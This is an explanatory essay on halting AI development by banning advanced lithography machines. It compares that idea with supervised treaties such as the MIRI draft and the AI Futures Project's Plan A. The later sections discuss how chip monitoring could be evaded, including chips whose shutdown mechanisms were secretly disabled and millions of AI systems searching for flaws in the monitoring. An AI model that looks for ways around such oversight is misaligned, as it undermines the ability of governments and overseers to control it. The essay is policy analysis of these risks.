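# Banning advanced chipmaking machines as part of a halt to AI development

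## How AI chips are made and what a halt to AI development would stop

Some people who want governments to halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would also ban the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Fabs, the factories that make chips, could then produce no new processors for AI. Existing processors would wear out, or governments would buy them back and destroy them. No government has adopted such a ban. Its supporters usually fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. *Building the Pause Button*, the campaign group PauseAI's plan for an international halt, is based on the view that creating superintelligence would put every life on earth at risk.

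The proposal focuses on chips because AI needs so many of them. An AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations AI requires, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) from Nvidia or a TPU (tensor processing unit) from Google. AI chips typically do this work tens to thousands of times better than an ordinary computer's processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $30,000 in mid-2025.

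### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but has TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) make them. TSMC's fabs produce roughly 90% of modern AI chips, by PauseAI's count. Each GPU in Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, consists of two dies, the rectangles of silicon on which the fab prints the circuits. A die measures about 800 square millimetres, about as large as a fab can make one, and the pair holds 336 billion transistors, or tiny electronic switches, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

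The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds the chips up in layers. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market in lithography machines, lists the steps for one layer. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, reactive gases etch away the excess material, and a beam of ions may tune the electrical properties of the silicon. The fab then strips off the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

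AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate this market, and they also print with ASML's most advanced machines. A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on a common base. Notebookcheck reported that for Rubin, Nvidia combines a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS-L with HBM4, a new generation of high-bandwidth memory. The finished modules go into servers in data centres. The largest data centres of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, each drawing about as much power as an average American home. Developers ran such chips for months to train one leading model.

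In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, examined this chain to see where China is weakest. The three bottlenecks they name are printing processor dies, making memory, and packaging. They consider printing dies the hardest to copy, and lithography the part of that step where supply is most concentrated. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. It also accounts for 90% of shipments of immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next most advanced.

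ASML itself depends on specialized suppliers. The German firm Zeiss has supplied the optics for all its lithography systems since the late 1980s, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. TRUMPF, also German, builds the laser for the EUV light source, and a handful of mostly Japanese companies make nearly all the world's photoresist. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, count 5,100 suppliers behind ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. Advocates of a halt are encouraged that a few firms, most of them in countries allied with the United States, perform steps that nobody else can, because a government that wants to stop the flow of AI chips has few firms to approach.

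### How lithography works

A lithography machine resembles a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, or bounces off it. Lenses or mirrors then focus a reduced image onto the photoresist, after which the machine shifts the wafer and prints the same pattern on the next spot. Finer patterns put more transistors into the same area. Light spreads as it travels, however, and this blurs any pattern that is too fine for the wavelength. ASML gives the limit as a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

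smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so half the pitch is roughly the width of a single line. The numerical aperture, or NA, measures how much light the optics collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process, such as the chemistry of the photoresist and the way the machine illuminates the mask. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but its physical limit is 0.25.

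Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). In a "dry" machine only air lies between the lens and the wafer, and the NA cannot exceed 1. An immersion DUV machine fills that gap with a thin film of purified water, which raises the NA to 1.35. With 193 nm light and a k1 of about 0.28, the result is:

0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, an article from about 2016, also puts the resolution limit of 193 nm light at 40 nm. A perfect process, with k1 at 0.25, would lower that limit only to about 36 nm.

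EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. Their standard optics have an NA of only 0.33, but the short wavelength more than makes up for it. With k1 at about 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

This matches the resolution listed for these machines in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. The company's newest model, High NA, has a numerical aperture of 0.55 and prints features as small as 8 nm.

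EUV has a single supplier largely because light of this wavelength is very hard to make and handle. Inside the source, a laser strikes 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Each droplet turns into a plasma that emits the light and, according to ZEISS, reaches around 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole optical path must be in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, and takes ZEISS months to produce. The complete machine costs between $150 million and $400 million.

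### Multiple patterning and the names of chip generations

Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a node and name it after a length, as in "7 nm". The name is a label, and nothing on the chip has to measure 7 nm. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from a semiconductor research firm, gives the tightest spacing of the metal wiring in several TSMC nodes. Set against the two limits worked out above, the figures look like this:

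| TSMC node | Smallest metal pitch | Half-pitch | One immersion DUV exposure (about 40 nm) | One EUV exposure (about 13 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "16 nm" and "12 nm" | 64 nm | 32 nm | Too coarse | Fine enough |
| "7 nm" | 40 nm | 20 nm | Too coarse | Fine enough |
| "5 nm" | 28 nm | 14 nm | Too coarse | Just fine enough |

Fabs nevertheless made "7 nm" chips before they had EUV in production. They used multiple patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another version, the fab prints coarse lines in a single exposure, grows a thin film along their sides, and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice divides the pitch by four.

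To produce the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's "5 nm" node, an immersion machine only has to print lines at four times that pitch, 112 nm, or a half-pitch of 56 nm. By the formula, that requires a k1 of 56 × 1.35 / 193, or about 0.39, well above the 0.25 limit. SemiAnalysis gets the same number and concludes that a fab could make "5 nm" chips without EUV. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, has already made "7 nm" chips this way, as TSMC did before it.

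This arithmetic covers only parallel lines, and a working circuit also needs cuts and connections. Michael Lercel of ASML says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that any layer with a pattern other than a regular grating takes more exposures than the theoretical number. ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a "7 nm" chip made with immersion machines and 9 for one made with EUV alone. ASML sells the EUV machines, so it had a reason to make the difference look large, and it made the count before anyone used EUV in mass production. The American Enterprise Institute estimates a smaller difference. It says a fab without EUV must expose each critical layer two, three or four times, but most layers are not critical, so the fab spends one and a half to two times as many hours per wafer on immersion machines as TSMC spends on EUV machines.

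Yield, the share of dies that work, suffers more. Every extra pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and an analyst quoted in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) expects this to cause more alignment errors and defects. Small losses compound, so if each pass spoiled 1% of the dies (an invented figure, for illustration), 9 passes would leave 91% of them intact and 34 passes would leave 71%. *The Lithography Loophole* estimates that SMIC's "5 nm" process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

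The extra work also takes time. The Belgian research centre imec (2018) found that patterning the dense layers of a "5 nm" chip with single EUV exposures took roughly 80% fewer process steps than using immersion alone, saving days or weeks on every batch of wafers. The cost of a wafer fell much less, by 20% when EUV was used for the cuts and connections and by only another 3.2% when it was also used for the critical lines.

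A commercial fab will not accept such penalties if it can buy EUV machines, but a government that badly wants the chips may. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that by October 2026 Chinese fabs were approaching "5 nm"-class chips with DUV, though experts doubted that going further would make economic sense. A ban that covered only EUV would therefore leave open a slow and expensive way of making AI chips, which is why the proposal also includes DUV machines.

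### What export controls do

Governments already restrict lithography machines, but their aim is to deny them to China, and they set no limit on how many the world builds. Under export controls, a company needs a licence to ship listed goods abroad, and its government can refuse one. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments later added rules for the more capable DUV machines. A bill before the US Senate, the MATCH Act, would stop all sales of immersion machines to China, according to *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein. ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines in 2025, up from 44 and 129 the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Chinese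 buyers took 70% of its immersion sales in 2024. Export controls show that a government can tell ASML where to sell, but they are poor evidence about a worldwide ban because ASML could keep growing while it obeyed them.

### What a research halt would stop and what it would leave

AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and data. With more and better chips, a developer can train a larger model or train it for longer. Better algorithms let developers reach the same AI capability with less computation, an improvement known as algorithmic progress. For example, FlashAttention reorganises a common calculation to suit the design of the chip, so that the same hardware finishes it sooner. Another example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a model processes each word. Developers can also improve models by better choosing and preparing the text, images and other data they learn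 from.

A research halt is a legal ban on work that makes AI systems more capable, including large training runs and research on better algorithms. It could also make publishing such research a crime. Its supporters describe its scope differently. PauseAI asks for an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, which sounds as if it would allow most AI research to continue. The companion essay to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, so preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Even under the broader ban, people could keep using existing systems such as ChatGPT, provided inspectors could check that the chips were running nothing else.

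The halt would affect algorithms most directly, because it would forbid the work that improves them. It could not withdraw methods that researchers have already published, and PauseAI concedes that software is harder to control than hardware because anyone can copy it. Data would continue to accumulate as people wrote and recorded more, but no one could lawfully use it to train a more capable model.

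The halt would restrict how owners use AI chips but not the supply of them. Nvidia could still design faster processors, TSMC could still make them, and data centres could still expand to run existing models. For this reason, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* pairs the research ban with an end to AI chip production. Under that plan, fabs would stay open, and monitors would check that they made only other kinds of chips, such as those for phones. A lithography ban would instead take away the machines used to make both AI chips and these other kinds.

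## What a ban on chipmaking machines would add to a halt on research

The idea of combining a research halt with a lithography ban exists mostly in outline. Its fullest statement is a reader's short comment under the July 2026 online announcement of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends a supervised slowdown called Plan A and also sketches Plan S, a shutdown of AI development. The commenter thought Plan S had overlooked that governments could also end production of new DUV and EUV machines when they ended the research, and then retire the machines already in fabs, which would take years or large payments to the owners. The stock of AI chips would then shrink by attrition, and the remaining chips would get more expensive. Governments could speed this up by buying chips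 back, either to destroy them or to use them for other work such as scientific simulation. New chips would fall back to roughly the level of 2005, or to another level governments chose.

The commenter admitted that banning advanced chipmaking machines would be much harder politically than stopping AI alone, because it would affect every kind of computer. But a shutdown agreement will probably break down one day, and the ban would make its collapse less dangerous because there would be fewer chips. Another reader called the proposal promising but said that everything depended on how fast someone could rebuild the chip industry. The commenter knew of no detailed analysis of this.

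### Other ways to cut off the supply

Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law*, mostly written in the early 2010s, discusses restricting chip factories because of a different worry, brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, so anyone who wanted to postpone it could try to slow Moore's law, the long trend towards faster and cheaper chips. Gwern thought chip factories were the best target. Governments could withhold research subsidies, regulate the industry, or impose penalties ranging from fines to military force. The essay names no machine to ban and does not argue that anyone should act. Gwern accepts that slower growth would lead to deaths in poor countries, and considers only whether such a policy could work.

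Gwern distinguishes between stopping research on better chips and eliminating the fabs. If the research stopped, progress would fade out once the fabs had found all the savings they could in existing methods. Knowledge from continued research would be of little use without fabs, since engineers could only make chips by hand in small, expensive batches.

A narrower idea is to ban or severely restrict faster versions of the parallel processors that AI uses, and leave ordinary processors alone. Engineers call these parallel processors SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) because they apply one operation to many numbers at once. Supporters compare the chips to enriched uranium. The physics of a simple atomic bomb is fairly well known, and research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Making the uranium and plutonium was harder and required huge plants and thousands of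 specialists. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on the material. By the same reasoning, governments should restrict the chips and leave AI researchers alone, and the damage outside AI would fall mainly on video games and cryptocurrency mining.

The most sweeping version would dismantle the whole supply chain for AI chips, including the leading fabs, the firms that equip them and the chips already in data centres. Governments would buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unrecorded chips. They might also have to watch former employees in case some started again in secret. Supporters say this would fall far short of mass surveillance and that consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in the past decade. It is hard to see how both claims could hold, because the fabs that make AI chips also make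 phone processors. A reader of *AI 2040* proposed a similar plan that was more explicit about know-how. Governments would destroy the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for building EUV machines, then disperse the teams so that their shared knowledge was lost.

Some earlier advocates would have relied on control of EUV machines alone. The newsletter Slow Boring suggested using ASML's monopoly to influence AI development, arguing that all modern fabs need its machines. SMIC has since weakened that argument by making "7 nm" chips without EUV.

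### Plans that keep the fabs open and supervise them

The best-developed plans for stopping or slowing AI leave the chipmaking machines alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades. Its central limit is on the size of a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps:

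- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The treaty would set a low upper limit on computation, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. People could still use today's AI models. Fabs would keep making AI chips, but inspectors would track each new chip from the factory, and owners would have to move any sizeable group of existing chips to monitored sites.

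Plan A goes further in the same direction and lets the supply of chips grow. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country can also wreck the other's AI data centres if the deal fails, an arrangement the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. Under the hardware rules listed in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either government halt them.

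| Proposal | Chipmaking machines | New AI chips | AI research | Existing AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab regulation, as Gwern describes it | Pressure on fabs in general | Slower improvement | Continues | No provision |
| Ban on faster parallel chips | No limit | No faster models | Continues | No provision |
| Dismantling the supply chain | Leading fabs and their suppliers close | None | No separate ban | Governments buy them back |
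| Lithography ban with a research halt | No new DUV or EUV machines; fabs retire the old ones | None, once the machines are gone | Stops | Attrition and buy-backs |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Keep running; export controls on non-members | Production continues under tracking | Ban on work towards superintelligence | Inspectors locate and monitor them |
| Plan A of the AI Futures Project | Keep running | Production grows under registration | Continues in public, with a brake on new algorithms | Owners move them to inspected sites |

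Supporters of a hardware ban argue that governments cannot reliably contain research but can find and close a few large factories. They also argue that if those factories stay open, computing power will build up during the halt and make ending the halt more dangerous.

### How well governments can contain ideas

A single published paper or departing employee can carry an algorithm abroad. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement recalled that the United States tried to restrict exports of cryptography in the 1990s and failed completely. AI research has been unusually open. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

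Even slow leakage would gradually weaken a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 after a little more than four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. A training run that the treaty now bans would then need no permission. They conclude that governments must stop the research, because otherwise the rules would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, and finally those in people's homes.

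Policing research is slow, too. Another reader of *AI 2040* imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter, though no benchmark confirms it, and complain to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time the two governments talk, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader guessed that such a system could slow progress by half at most, and trusted governments more to regulate "physical objects" such as fabs and EUV machines. The reader was criticizing Plan A, which requires officials to sort acceptable research from dangerous research. A complete halt would give officials fewer borderline cases.

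Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview and for whistleblower programmes to cover. The United States has restricted publication on military radar since the Second World War, and restricts nuclear weapons research even more tightly. These restrictions are only a partial precedent for a research halt, because they kept results from foreigners while government laboratories continued the work. A halt has to stop the laboratories themselves, including any that belong to the governments enforcing it.

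Governments would probably find large experiments easiest to stop, because those need thousands of chips, and would struggle more with small ones. Scher and colleagues also warn that once AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, controls on training will not be enough and inspectors will have to check what existing models are doing. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project thought the leading companies were close to that point. Once AI systems reach it, a halt that leaves millions of AI chips running existing models would also leave the capacity to do a lot of forbidden research. Having fewer chips would reduce that capacity.

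### How visible the factories are

The second premise has better support, at least for the most advanced chips. Gwern cites a count of about 20 manufacturers at the 130 nm node and only 5 at 22 nm and 20 nm. Rising costs drove the others out. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by the mid-2010s TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion. Builders of one Intel fab moved 875,000 cubic yards of earth and used a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. Fabs can draw 55 to 65 megawatts. Gwern concludes that a government would have great trouble building a competitive fab in secret.

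Fabs are also easily disrupted. In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba plant that made flash memory dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant took two days to return to full operation and lost a fifth of its output for the quarter. A secret fab would need a steady supply of power, specialised materials and parts, and someone could notice any of the deliveries.

Gwern's comparison with black markets suggests that cheating would more likely take the form of extra production at legitimate factories. Illegal drugs come from many small, simple laboratories, but a chip industry cannot work that way. Counterfeit electronics often come from legitimate factories that run an extra shift. Diversion of this kind would be a bigger problem for a plan that keeps fabs open under supervision than for one that closes them. Inspectors of open fabs must account for every wafer and know what each finished chip is for,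 whereas under a full lithography ban a working machine would itself be a violation.

Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Gwern counts only eight nuclear powers nearly seventy years after Hiroshima, fewer than many people expected in the 1940s, and several countries gave up their weapons or programmes. Newcomers have mostly built crude bombs. Gwern takes this as evidence that governments can suppress the most advanced form of a technology more easily than its early forms, partly because experts pass on much of their skill through practice rather than in writing. That supports a ban on EUV machines, but it is less reassuring about older DUV machines, which more companies know how to build.

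The uranium analogy fails in two ways. First, physics limits how far clever design can reduce the amount of material in a bomb. Nobody knows of a similar limit on the computation needed for AI, and that amount has been falling quickly. Second, millions of people have a graphics card at home, whereas highly enriched uranium was never a consumer product. However, Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret.

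Countries may also be unwilling to close a factory even if they know where it is. Gwern notes that the United States considered attacking the Soviet nuclear programme when only the United States had the bomb, but chose an arms race instead. The case for an attack was clearer then than it is for chip fabs now, so Gwern was virtually certain that no country would ever bomb a fab to delay AI. Gwern also doubted that China would join an agreement, since its government depends on economic growth and tends to see international rules as tools of its rivals. If that is right, the small number of factories makes the ban easier to enforce only in countries that have already agreed to it.

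### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that piles up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. A reader of *AI 2040* raised it as an objection to Plan S, which would let chipmaking and chip research continue. If the shutdown lasted for decades and then failed, developers would resume work with far more and far better chips. The reader thought this could make the shutdown harmful on balance, and wanted governments to cut fab capacity and ban research on more efficient chips.

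The size of the effect is easy to estimate if past trends continue. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computing power at about 30% a year. The same money then buys 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much computing power each year:

after 10 years: 1.43^10 ≈ 35 times as much

after 20 years: 1.43^20 ≈ 1,250 times as much

Developers who resumed after twenty years could start with training runs a thousand times larger than any before, without spending more or using new algorithms. They would skip the intermediate sizes, where safety researchers might have found problems while the systems were still weak.

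How much a ban on chipmaking machines would add to a research halt depends on how likely the halt agreement is to fail. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who wrote Plan A see a 48% chance of their deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the same odds held for a second decade, the deal would have about a 27% chance of lasting twenty years in good condition. A research halt is a different agreement and might do better or worse, but nobody planning one for decades can treat its collapse as a remote possibility.

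The growth figures probably overstate the overhang, though, because the 30% annual fall in prices happened in a booming market. A halt would remove the customers who want chips for ever larger training runs, so chipmakers would have less reason to pay for new fabs. Demand for running existing models would remain, but nobody knows how much investment it could support. A lithography ban would stop the growth regardless of demand.

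A case described by Gwern suggests that chipmakers would not automatically make up for lost progress once governments lifted a ban. In October 2011, floods struck the centre of Thailand's hard drive industry, which made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Until then, the price of storage had halved about every year. If research had continued in the background, prices should have dropped steeply once the factories reopened, but they did not. The storage company Backblaze had paid as little as 4 cents per gigabyte before the floods and did not get that price again for two years, although industry experts had predicted a recovery within three months to a year. Prices then fell more slowly than they had before the floods. The floods were not the only cause, since hard drive makers were merging at the time and customers were turning to tablets.

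A quick recovery would be less likely after a lithography ban than after a flood, because machines and teams would have been gone for years. But the builders would know that EUV works. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that once the atomic bomb existed, any powerful country could develop one, because the main secret was that it was possible. A reader who favoured dismantling the industry guessed that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

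A ban on new machines would also leave existing chips untouched at first. Data centres that run chatbots can switch to training, so the world would enter the halt with a large stock of computing power ready to train AI if the halt ended. If the agreement failed in its second year, the ban would have achieved almost nothing. Its benefit would grow as chips wore out or governments bought them back.

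### Whether supervision would do the same for less

Supporters of supervision object that a lithography ban takes chips away from everyone to control a few hundred large data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about Plan A, say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. They estimate that the first round of verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and electricity use. Preparing the technology to monitor the data centres would take another year or two.

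Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which stays cheap even though its makers and sellers register with the government and accept inspections. It guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated American industries. The United States took a step in this direction in January 2026, when it began requiring chipmakers to verify the identity of certain customers. Nobody has tested the full system, and these costs are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for supervision to cost as much as giving up advanced chips.

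Supervision would also hurt investors. Plan A begins with a temporary full shutdown, and a reader who preferred dismantling expected the plan's announcement to cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as dismantling would. Another participant replied that investors would see a good chance of the industry recovering under Plan A, and a much smaller one after an order to destroy it.

The better argument for a ban is that it would give other countries more time to respond if one decided to cheat openly. Under supervision, the chips are installed and connected to power, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own treaty. They say that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed, which would give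 others time to intervene. They chose supervision anyway because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI and expect strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough. They say they may not have struck the best balance.

Under Plan A, a country that cheated would face the threat of having its data centres destroyed. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, raises the worry that this could take too long. A delay of days might be fatal if the cheater had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and was ready to fly in troops to defend the buildings. The cheater might also have millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, looking for flaws in the monitoring. The critique suggests safeguards, such as keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. Some of these problems arise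 because Plan A lets AI become so capable and plentiful, and a treaty that stopped training at 10^24 FLOP would face a milder version of them.

The two supervised plans rest on different assumptions about what makes a secret project dangerous. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China hides about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents (a unit that measures AI chips against one Nvidia H100). With only a four-hundredth of the total, the hidden project advances slowly and stays far behind the public leaders. In a reply, the AI Futures Project used this reasoning to argue against dismantling the industry. It said a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would mean little under Plan A but might give its owner a decisive lead in a world without other AI chips. Scher and colleagues instead say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

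Which view is right depends on the threat. A country's share of the world's chips matters if the fear is that it will gain power over others, because rivals with more chips can defend themselves. But if the fear is that someone will build a system nobody can control, 100,000 chips are just as dangerous however many chips others have. Supporters of a lithography ban mostly have this second fear, so the reply about relative advantage should persuade them less than it would a defence ministry.

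The reader who had proposed dismantling also disputed how long a hidden project could last. The reader thought that most of its chips would fail after about five years of use, that it could not buy replacements, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding it. The reader also argued that even a successful project would need factories and robots to turn its software into physical power, and these would stand out in a world without advanced chips. Another participant answered that the temptation would remain, because either power could gain an advantage from AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed, even if both feared the technology. Neither side offered evidence for its odds of detection. If about 1.5% of chips escape tracing, as the estimate for Plan A implies, 3 million H100-equivalents would be missing from a stock of 200 million, and intelligence agencies would have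 to look for them under either approach.

Some proposals fall between a lithography ban and full supervision. The companion essay to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a plan that would stop production only of AI chips. A contributor to *AI 2040* favoured heavy limits on the supply of chips and light limits on algorithms, and thought this alone might delay AI development by 15–30 years. Either approach would prevent most of the overhang and preserve ordinary electronics. However, the machines would survive, so a government that left the agreement could start making AI chips again within months, roughly the time it takes to process a wafer, without first rebuilding an industry.

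### Whether scarce chips would push effort into algorithms

Scarce chips give researchers more reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. If they succeed, a hardware ban could produce what its supporters fear, dangerous AI that runs on a small number of ordinary chips. Gwern described an early version of this trade-off, in which slower hardware would delay brain emulation, which needs vast computing power, and so make it more likely that AI built from clever software would arrive first.

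Plan A responds to this objection with the reverse of a hardware ban. It lets computing power grow and tries to slow progress in algorithms by making companies publish their findings, so that research gives them less advantage over competitors. The AI Futures Project prefers progress through larger data centres because other countries can see a data centre and, if necessary, destroy it. Nobody can take back an algorithm, and a secret project can use it as soon as it becomes public.

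Supporters of the ban reply that they want to stop the research as well. A shortage of chips would then give people more reason to do the research illegally, but it would also deprive them of the computing power they need for it. Researchers usually have to try an idea on a large model before they know whether it helps, and many improvements only help at large scale. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argued that sudden leaps that work with far less computation than the leading models use have been rare. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, one of the largest advances on record, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

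On its own, a ban on chipmaking machines would probably delay AI development by less than the cut in computing power suggests, because better algorithms can make up for lost hardware. As a rough calculation, suppose that attrition and buy-backs cut the world's AI computing power to a thousandth. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, they would make up the loss in a little over six years, because 3^6.3 is about 1,000. If the research halt slowed that improvement to a tenth of its usual pace, this would take about 63 years. The ban would also help slow the improvement by denying secret researchers the chips for their experiments.

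These figures assume that progress continues through small improvements to current methods. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would fail if someone found a new approach to AI that needed far less computation than today's. A lithography ban would do somewhat better because it would eventually leave fewer fast processors of every kind. But this would take many years, and until then anyone who found such an approach could run it on computers that people already own.

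## Choosing which machines to ban and what would be lost with them

Governments would first have to decide which lithography machines to ban. An EUV-only ban would leave every DUV machine legal. An immersion ban would cover EUV and immersion DUV machines but spare dry DUV machines. A full DUV ban would cover all machines that use light of 248 nm or shorter, leaving only older machines that use 365 nm light. Governments could instead set a design limit, a rule about which chips fabs may print, without banning any machines. The table compares these options. It measures usefulness for AI by how many of the best chips possible under each option would match one H100, based on Nvidia's published peak speeds.

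| Option | Finest machines left | Best chips made with such machines | Chips needed to match one H100 | Main loss outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV-only ban | Immersion DUV | "7 nm", the best until about 2019 | About 3 | A few years of progress in phones and laptops |
| Immersion ban | Dry DUV | "65 nm" and some "45 nm", the best until about 2008 | At least several dozen | Modern phones, laptops and memory |
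| Full DUV ban | 365 nm machines | "350 nm", the best until about 1997 | Thousands | Nearly all digital electronics |
| Design limit | All | Anything under the limit | Depends on the limit | Fast graphics cards |

### Banning only EUV

Banning only EUV machines would take the industry back less than a decade, which is not very far for AI. TSMC began mass-producing "7 nm" chips on immersion machines in 2018, and *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) dates the first consumer electronics with EUV-made chips to 2019. Nvidia's A100, a "7 nm" chip from 2020, can be made without EUV. Three A100s match one H100 but use a little under twice as much electricity. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s, and it trained GPT-3 on an even older "12 nm" chip, the V100.

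China, which cannot buy EUV machines, shows what an AI industry looks like without them. Ball (2025) told a committee of the US Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that every chip made by companies like Huawei, and all the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips, comes from ASML's immersion machines. China's AI industry is small by American standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's total chip capacity at 1–2% of that of the American-led industry.

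But China also started late and faces restrictions on other equipment. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have more experience and would keep their immersion machines under an EUV-only ban. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 immersion machines Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could support several million "7 nm" wafers. If "several" means three million a year, each machine accounts for about 33,000 wafers. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size, and suppose only a fifth of them work:

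33,000 wafers × 60 dies × 0.2 ≈ 400,000 working dies a year

If the chips were as fast as A100s, each machine could produce the equivalent of about 125,000 H100s a year, provided the rest of the fab and the memory suppliers kept up. On these figures, an EUV-only ban would make AI chips more expensive but not scarce.

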